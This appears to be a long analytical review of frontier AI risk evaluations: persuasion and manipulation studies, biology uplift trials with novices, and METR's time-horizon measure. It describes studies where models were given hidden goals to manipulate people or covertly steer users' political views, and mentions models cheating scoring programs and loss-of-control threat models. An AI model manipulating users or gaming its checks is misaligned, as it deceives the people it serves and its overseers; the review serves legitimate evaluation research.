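There is a good argument for monitoring even if one doubts the criteria. A tester can find out before release whether an exploit works on a given computer. The effect of a political message is harder to test in advance because it depends on who reads it, whether they trust the sender and how many other people receive it. A message that may do no harm when one account posts it might do a lot when ten thousand coordinated accounts do. A company watching its own service might notice those accounts, which a tester examining only the model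 can't see.

An anonymous safety researcher unaffiliated with OpenAI defended the removal to Goldman and Kahn on similar grounds. The researcher said that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is more ambivalent than the risk of a weapons attack. Persuasion can also be useful. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. A threshold based on persuasiveness alone would rate such a chatbot as dangerous as an equally persuasive one used for propaganda.

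But monitoring finds a campaign only after it has started. It also covers only what passes through the company's own systems, so it would do little about a model whose weights anyone can download. And a company can both monitor and test. OpenAI tests for cyber capability before release and monitors for cyberattacks afterward.

### The objection that persuasion could be irreversible

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the fullest criticism in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepts that a company can reasonably leave out harms that society can deal with after they begin, but argues that a sufficiently persuasive model could convince people that there was nothing to undo. It could also convince them that it wasn't very persuasive, which would undermine any monitoring that relies on human judgement. In his view, OpenAI treats persuasion as an ordinary, reversible problem and ignores what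 it might become. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI should at least have kept it as a research category.

Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research organisations, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI had ignored context. She said persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, and people living under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a trend of companies lowering a risk's priority just as their systems approach it.

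Mowshowitz's argument about irreversibility is strongest for a model at the old Critical level, and nobody has shown that such a model exists. The demand that OpenAI make persuasion a research category is much more modest and harder to rebut. Persuasion could contribute to severe harm, so it seems to belong in that category at least as much as sandbagging does. Listing it there would have committed OpenAI to more research without requiring it to delay any release.

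### How Google DeepMind tests for manipulation

Google DeepMind made the opposite choice in September 2025, when Flynn and colleagues announced a Critical Capability Level. It covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" in high-stakes contexts, if that misuse could reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale.

Google DeepMind also tested for persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods behind the manipulation results in the company's safety documents for Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India, covering public policy, finance and health. Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the topic with the model for at least five exchanges, while a control group read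 information cards. The cards also favoured one side, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to one-sided written information. Afterwards, participants rated the belief again and decided whether to make two commitments, one involving money.

The model always had a hidden goal. In one condition, the researchers told it to use specific manipulative techniques. In the other, they didn't tell it to manipulate and instructed it not to deceive anyone. This let them measure efficacy (how much people changed) separately from propensity (how often the model used manipulative techniques). The model could change beliefs and behaviour, but using manipulative techniques more often didn't consistently predict more success. Results also differed between topics and between countries, so a company that tested only British participants on public policy could be wrong about Indian participants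 and health.

This research weakens the claim that nobody can test for manipulation before release. Akbulut and colleagues also explain why a cheaper benchmark that examines the model's words can't measure whether manipulation succeeds, since success requires a person to change their mind. Their own method is limited because they couldn't ethically cause serious harm. They instead measured small commitments by paid participants, which are far less serious than the severe harm in Google DeepMind's threshold.

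They also define manipulation more narrowly than OpenAI defined persuasion in 2023. Manipulation gets around people's ability to reason, unlike rational persuasion, which gives them facts and reasons they can examine. A model that changed millions of votes with accurate facts would have been highly capable under OpenAI's old definition, but it might not be manipulative under the narrower one. Yet a government worried about a foreign campaign may not care much which method the campaign used.

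Companies can train models not to manipulate, which helps OpenAI's case for relying on rules about model behaviour. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulative behaviour in conversations, compared 13 models. Four of the five with the highest general ability scores, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, also showed the strongest tendency to manipulate. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But the benchmark measured only the tendency to manipulate, so it doesn't show how persuasive GPT-5.4 would be if a propagandist got past its training.

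### AI against debate champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a human or an AI that argued for it. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about a neutral topic.

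To find strong human persuaders, the researchers held a four-round tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the top tenth back. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the issues. The best persuaders in these groups could win bonuses of up to £1,000. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

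| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of live practice | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 16 hours of paid preparation and 7 hours of live practice | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

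The AI's advantage came largely from speed and volume. In the first experiment, its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

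These results mostly support the critics. AI systems changed opinions by about 13 points in the first experiment, nearly three times as much as random members of the public. In 2023, OpenAI gave a conversation with a random person as one example of Medium persuasiveness, so the tested systems were probably above that level. They included OpenAI models. If OpenAI had kept the category, it would have had to decide whether to rate its models High, and a High rating after safeguards would have blocked their release. The experiments also show that testers can measure persuasion against a demanding human standard without waiting for a real campaign.

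The tie at human speed is weak support for OpenAI's position, because a propagandist would have no reason to slow the model down. In 2023, OpenAI was worried specifically about cheap, abundant persuasion.

But the results are far below the old Critical level. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, well above the 24–34% for the human groups. Still, a model that fails to convince about half of initial opponents on ordinary policy questions can't persuade "almost anyone" to act against their own interests. Everyone in the experiment had also agreed to have the conversation, which real voters might not do.

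### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could bring up the subject naturally. The other two groups used a normal chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

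The researchers asked participants how strongly they supported a payment of $1,500 a month. In a later analysis, they treated the answers as votes on a hypothetical ballot proposal, counting neutral answers as votes against. Eight weeks of covert argument moved support by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the one open conversation moved it by 21. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the effect on this question alone could easily be zero. On a scale combining three questions, the covert effect was barely statistically significant and about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

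Part of the explanation is that most people rarely saw the argument. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered it, even though the researchers had responded to low exposure after five weeks by adding an economics news story and suggested conversation topics. The message was also weak when people did receive it. A typical covert conversation had 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Even after Velez and colleagues adjusted for people who never received the message, the covert effect was only about a fifth of the open one.

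This helps OpenAI because it suggests that quietly changing a popular chatbot's instructions would not, by itself, cause a rapid political catastrophe, and it supports the view that a test of one persuasive conversation can greatly overstate the effect of ordinary use. If such a conversation moves opinion by 21 points but only 5% of users ever have one, the average shift across all users is about 1 point. The 21-point shift may also fade, since the researchers measured it immediately after the conversation. In a separate test about social media, about 60% of the initial effect remained three weeks later.

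The comparison doesn't settle the dispute, because Velez and colleagues tested one threat model, in which a company covertly steers its own users. They didn't test a foreign government running thousands of fake accounts, or a fraudster who starts the conversation and keeps it going. They also chose a restrained instruction and didn't train the chatbot to be more persuasive, so a determined company might have a larger effect. On the other hand, they picked an issue on which opinions should be fairly easy to change and paid people to keep using the chatbot. They point out that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

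OpenAI prefers to monitor for customers who misuse its models, but in Velez and colleagues' threat model the company itself would be the manipulator, and it could hardly be trusted to report its own campaign. They suggest that outsiders could audit chatbots by sending them the same questions repeatedly and checking whether their answers become more political. Users also noticed something, as those in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

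The time required may explain part of OpenAI's reluctance to test. A trial with twelve weeks of use would barely fit between two of its releases, since GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra within three months. Conversation experiments are quicker, and OpenAI could run them before release to estimate how much a model changes the mind of someone who talks to it. Monitoring after release could then help estimate how many people have such conversations. A threshold based on the first estimate would sometimes be too cautious, but OpenAI already accepts excess caution in biology, where it counts a model's refusals as correct answers.

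## Biological weapons risk measured by knowledge tests and by trials with novices

OpenAI's High threshold in biology depends on how much a model helps a novice. The most direct test is to give some novices a model and others only the internet, then compare how far each group gets in a laboratory. Researchers have rarely done this, and most of the evidence comes from written questions that testers put to the model alone.

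*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls these two methods bottleneck assessments and threat simulations. In a bottleneck assessment, testers check whether a model has an ability that experts believe would remove an obstacle to severe harm. In a threat simulation, people attempt a large part of the threat scenario with and without the model, and testers compare how often they succeed. Both methods serve the same purpose, but the value of a bottleneck assessment depends on how accurately the experts have identified what holds attackers back.

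### A test written by virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a widely used written test, has 279 questions about laboratory methods and working out why an experiment went wrong. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virology experts developed and reviewed the questions, 172 of which include images, and the test excludes explicitly hazardous material.

Experts score badly on the test, with 21.1% on the questions without images. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models for developers, gives an expert baseline of 21.6% for the full test. AI models passed that level in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as METR (2026) reports. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, roughly three percentage points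 more than GPT-6 Astra. It scored about the same on a newer version of the test that is harder to pass with shortcuts.

SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores, whereas OpenAI has counted refusals as correct. If a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and answers 48 of the other 80 correctly, it scores 60% by SecureBio's method and 68% by OpenAI's.

The experts scored low partly because a test-taker has to pick out every correct statement from a list, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If each question had five statements and mistakes were independent, someone who judged 74% of the statements correctly would get about 22% of the questions right, and someone who judged 91% correctly would get about 62%. So the model is better than the experts, but not three times better in ways that would matter in a laboratory. The experts can also do the physical work, which the test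 doesn't measure.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Between June and August 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest trial of novices in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions on how to reach them. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

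The participants attempted five tasks with low-risk materials. Three were the core of the study because together they model the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself.

The model group could use the leading systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 became available to them about two weeks before the end. The researchers had the models' safety classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests) switched off.

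Four people in the model group completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group. The model group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models seriously hindering novices or more than doubling their chances of success.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* breaks the results down by task:

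| Task | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Precise pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, although the one for growing cells came close. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference for growing cells was significant, with 80% succeeding in the model group against 63% in the other group. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they hadn't planned, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that access to models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

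I would take from this that the models of mid-2025 probably helped a little and probably didn't help enormously.

Before the results were out, a panel of specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) expected much more success. They predicted that 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of the internet group.

### Asking, judging and doing

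Part of the gap between a model's answers and a novice's results appears even in tasks that require no lab work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology tasks done entirely on a computer, including the VCT. Ten participants had no scientific background, and another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, did the longer coding tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. But the models often did better alone than with a novice in charge.

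A novice can miss a good answer by asking the wrong question or by not recognising which answer is right. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in tests such as the VCT, using technical language. A beginner whose cultured cells are dying may not know which details to mention. About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although more than 60% of VCT questions include one.

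Both the model group and the internet group named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which would make sense if watching someone handle cells teaches hands-on skill better than reading about it. Over time, people in the model group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found a cause of the disappointing result other than poor manual skill. It looked at the task of assembling DNA, which starts with choosing the right pieces from a supplied collection, a step that needs no manual skill.

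Rodriguez and colleagues found that, of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, 27 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four more used the wrong assembly method. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. The original analysis had made it look as though most of the people who didn't finish had failed at the bench, because 56 of the 60 had requested the correct materials. However, many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones.

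If all 60 had had a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished, or 32% of the whole model group, compared with 18% of the internet group. The true figure would probably be lower, because people who plan well are likely to be better at lab work too. Still, bad advice was an important part of the problem, and better models can fix that part. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written prompts much better.

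### Trials are slow and few people finish

The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. By then, the models it had tested were out of date. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models by early December.

Written tests fit a developer's schedule much better than trials with novices. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later, and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the model's release. The novice trial's laboratory work alone lasted eight weeks, more than twice as long as SecureBio's whole assessment.

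This is good evidence that speed and cost affect what developers measure, but the threat model matters too. The Frontier Model Forum helped to fund the trial, in which 153 paid participants spent a summer in a laboratory. The threat model made this expensive test worth running once, but it hasn't been enough to make developers repeat it for each new model.

A trial in which few people finish the task also needs many participants to detect a difference. Suppose that a model doubles a novice's chance of finishing, from 5% to 10%, and that a trial has 100 people in each group. On average, five people finish without the model and ten finish with it. But if five finish without it, at least 13 must finish with it for the difference to be statistically significant in a standard one-sided test at the 5% level. Because both numbers vary by chance, the trial would detect the doubling only about 28%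 of the time. To raise that to 80%, the researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group.

Hong and colleagues chose their sample size on the assumption that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would complete the core tasks. So few participants completed them that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

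The trial could have used easier tasks, so that more people finished, or measured only partial progress. Either change would have made a difference between groups easier to detect. But someone who completes half of the process hasn't made a virus, so the more sensitive measure is also a less direct measure of the threat.

### What developers do when the evidence conflicts

When a model seems able to remove a bottleneck, the Frontier Model Forum says developers may add precautionary safeguards or run a more demanding assessment, such as a threat simulation. Several developers have added safeguards without waiting for the more demanding assessment. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that multiple companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices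 develop biological weapons.

Active Site's null result doesn't seem to have changed this. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, published seven months after the trial's results, OpenAI still treated the model as High in biology as a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, has separate sets of evaluations for High and Critical biological capability. OpenAI again rated both GPT-6.2 models High in biology, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

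OpenAI's routine tests still measure the model alone. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for the life sciences, names eight biological and chemical evaluations, none of which appears to be a trial with novices.

Some newer tests are closer to laboratory work but still don't involve novices. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone, using harmless organisms. This test is relevant to a different threat model, in which automation replaces much of the user's manual skill. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks that use raw experimental data, because tests built on carefully selected figures from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday work. That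 should make scores more realistic, but a model that can interpret raw data may still be of little use to a novice who doesn't upload any.

### Is a high score enough?

The first argument for acting on a high score is that the contrary evidence is weak. The trial's main result can't rule out a doubling of novices' success, and the models it used are more than a year old. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI and weren't allowed to study between sessions, whereas a determined attacker could practise for longer. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

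People with a little training might also misuse a model. They could ask better questions than novices and catch more mistakes, so a trial of complete beginners may miss the people who would gain the most.

Even an uncertain increase in risk matters because an outbreak could do so much harm. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found that models made novices five times as successful. The forecast risk rises less than laboratory success, presumably because an attacker faces other obstacles too. But doubling the risk would still be terrible if, to take an invented figure, the chance of such an outbreak were 1% a year.

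However, a high score no longer distinguishes between models. Leading models have outscored experts on virology questions since early 2025, and at least one of them gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory. If beating experts is enough for a High rating, every new leading model will get one, whether or not it would help a novice more than the previous one. Developers could raise the passing score, but without more trials they would have little basis for choosing a new one.

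Too much caution is also harmful, because much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is also useful for developing vaccines, and safeguards that block weapons-makers may block vaccine developers too. OpenAI tries to reduce this harm for GPT-Rosalind-6 with what it calls "trust-based access", but a student or a small laboratory may find it harder to qualify than a large company.

On balance, a high score on a written test justifies temporary safeguards, because waiting for a trial means releasing the model before anyone knows whether it helps novices. Only a trial in which novices use the model can show that it gives them meaningful help. A low score is more convincing evidence, because a model that can't answer basic troubleshooting questions is unlikely to guide a beginner through months of laboratory work. A low score could therefore clear a model without a trial, but the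 leading models no longer get low scores.

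## METR's time horizon, a risk measure expressed in hours of human work

METR studies AI capabilities mainly because it worries about catastrophes. Its first public report, in July 2023, examined whether AI agents (models that use tools and carry out many steps on their own) could acquire resources and copy themselves. According to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), one aim of its capabilities research is to find better predictors of abilities that could lead to loss of control. Yet METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is expressed in hours of human work. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a four-hour horizon at 50% should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

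Hours of human work suit the threat model behind OpenAI's AI self-improvement category, in which AI takes over AI research and progress outpaces oversight. In this scenario AI replaces skilled labour, so it makes sense to measure how much of that labour a model can do. A developer could then run far more AI researchers than it could hire human ones. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR cited economic models in which automation compresses many years of progress into months.

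Hours are also easier to interpret than test scores. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, begins by noting that the real-world meaning of benchmark performance is unclear. A score of 60% means little to someone who hasn't seen the questions, but most people have some idea of what a programmer can do in four hours. And a scale in hours has no maximum, so METR can put a model from 2019 and one from 2026 on the same chart.

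### How METR calculates a horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents.

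*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that about four people usually attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which reduces the influence of one very slow person. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For the 29% of tasks that had no valid human time, METR used an expert's estimate.

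The choice of people can make the measured times longer or shorter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that they were paid $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour, partly for beating everyone else's time, which should shorten their times. But these professionals are new to each project, like freelancers or recent hires, so METR thinks they take longer than people who do equivalent work every day. If an AI company's own engineers would need half as long, a four-hour horizon would represent only two hours of their work.

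To test a model, METR first tries out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks, then has the model attempt each task in the main suite six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated, for example by exploiting a bug in the scoring program. METR then fits a curve to the successes and failures:

P = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

P is the probability that the model completes a task of length t, h is the model's horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and P is 50%.

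Suppose h is 4 hours and β is 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, because log₂ 4 − log₂ 1 = 2, so the chance of success is σ(0.6 × 2) = σ(1.2), or about 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the chance of success is σ(−1.2), or about 23%.

The same curve reaches 80% at 48 minutes and 99% at a little over one minute, so a model with a four-hour horizon may be highly reliable only on very short tasks. METR publishes 80% horizons but not 99% ones. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. Many users would want to know about high reliability, but the cost of building tasks limits what METR can measure.

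A model's chance of success on a particular task can be far from 50% even when the task's length matches the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. This variation affects how much a company can gain by retrying. If a model has a 23% chance on a 16-hour task and its attempts are independent, five attempts give it a 73% chance of at least one success. But retrying doesn't help with tasks the model always fails.

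### A trend that depends on the tasks

The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had a horizon of just under an hour.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or the scoring was easy to cheat. It also switched testing software, which had a relatively small effect. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the trend became steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

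METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The horizon therefore depends on both the model and the collection of tasks. This is a problem for construct validity, because nobody has defined the population of tasks the suite is meant to represent.

The latest estimates are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which METR published in November. They estimate that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are still largely software, double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original pace. The researchers also found that the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

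The rate of growth is more trustworthy than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to account for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, because it would then have underestimated the length of those tasks. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

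Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth either, but they question what a doubling means. They estimated how hard each task was for AI systems and found that difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A small improvement in ability could therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase, but a much harder one. A straight line on METR's chart doesn't necessarily mean the underlying ability grew steadily.

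### What the suite leaves out

Software and machine-learning tasks are a sensible choice for someone worried about automated AI research, because researchers spend much of their time on such work. METR has other reasons for making the tasks self-contained and scoring them with programs. Evaluating one model takes around a thousand runs and one to two weeks, even without people grading every answer. METR also wants instructions clear enough to be fair to both humans and models.

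The resulting suite has few of the difficulties of an ordinary job. Kwa notes that none of the tasks involves a back-and-forth with another person. The tasks also involve no physical work, and a worker never has to find out what the client really wants. When METR applied the same method to using a computer by sight, it found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

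Even within software, automatic tests can overstate the quality of AI-written code. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had software project maintainers review AI-written changes that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes. METR had earlier found problems with test coverage, formatting and code quality in code that scored well.

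METR is open about most of this and has published replies to common misreadings. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can work alone for four hours. It also doesn't mean a model can do anything a person can do in four hours. An eight-hour horizon wouldn't let AI automate every job, because most jobs involve other people and goals that no algorithm can score. Stringing together 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems doesn't create a 1,000-hour task, because separate workers could do them in parallel. METR counts only work that can't be split so easily, such as debugging a complex system where each repair reveals a new fault.

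Kwa adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. A model that needs half as many interventions may fail in more complicated ways, and each failure could take a person longer to fix.

### Why the measure is getting harder to extend

METR's time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. If the model passes nearly every task in the suite, that length lies beyond most of the data. This was already a serious problem by March 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

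Choices in the analysis also matter more when few tasks are hard enough for the models being tested. METR (2026) explained in a note on its statistical assumptions that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier models less.

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. If METR had four people attempt each of 30 tasks that take 40 hours, the 4,800 hours of skilled work would cost between $360,000 and $1.2 million at the pay and bonus rates above, assuming everyone succeeded. In version 1.1, METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks it estimated would take eight hours or more. The timings were therefore weakest for the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

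Even with more money, models may become better at gradable tasks than at the work those tasks are supposed to represent, because AI training favours skills that are easy to check. Very long tasks also raise a conceptual problem. People rarely work for months without talking to anyone, so it is unclear whether a model with a three-year horizon should be able to complete a three-year project alone or with the usual feedback from a manager. Kwa says there is no right answer, because nothing in the suite would settle it.

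In November METR added tasks that require more judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tests are slow and partly subjective, and METR can't easily turn their results into hours. METR put its purpose ahead of ease of grading and ran them anyway, because AI research involves deciding what is worth studying.

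### One number for two purposes

METR's chart has become a general public measure of AI progress. Nguyen and Fithian note that the New York Times compared it to Moore's law, the long-running growth in computer chip power, and that the chart helped prompt calls to slow AI development. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes social media posts that share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

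Researchers have also used the time horizon to study economic questions. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which examines how coding agents change the economics of software, extends the trend to estimate when the horizon reaches a working day, week, month and year, but warns that these dates don't forecast when AI will replace products. The dates depend heavily on the growth rate. A 27-hour horizon would reach a 2,000-hour working year in under two years if it doubled every 3.6 months, but in about three and a half years if it doubled every seven.

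An employer has several reasons to distrust METR's time horizon. METR didn't sample its tasks from the jobs people do, and a 50% success rate is too low for work that is hard to check. Kwa says some tasks are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. OpenAI also found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with known prices. Longer jobs should generally pay more and be harder for models, so models should succeed less often at expensive jobs. Kwa doesn't know why they don't.

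The time horizon is a better fit for AI research, but it still doesn't measure the speed of research. In a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools. The best models at the time already had horizons of an hour or more. To convert a horizon into a speed-up, METR would need to know how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing the rest of the work themselves.

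Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmarks and real research is enormous. OpenAI and Google have published horizons for work inside their own companies. Naam compared these with METR-style horizons, which he inferred from the same models' scores on a general capability index. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The inference adds error and, as Naam discusses, some real requests may be impossible to fulfil, but it would take a very large error to explain a factor of 33.

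There is a better case for using the doubling time for both purposes. In July 2025, METR examined nine benchmarks, in fields including mathematics, robotics and self-driving, and found broadly similar rates of improvement even though the horizons differed greatly. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers. METR's 3.6-month doubling time also comes largely from software tasks. It is good evidence about the kind of work AI companies can train models to do, but much weaker evidence about nursing or management.

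### Looking inside Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating AI progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's automation of research is a plausible cause.

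A time horizon can't establish whether a company meets these conditions. A model might complete very long tasks without doubling the company's progress if there isn't enough computing power to run its experiments. In addition, METR's published horizons cover public models, but companies do research with models they haven't released.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) reviewed that evidence in May and found it weak, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting accurate survey answers. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could do all of the research.

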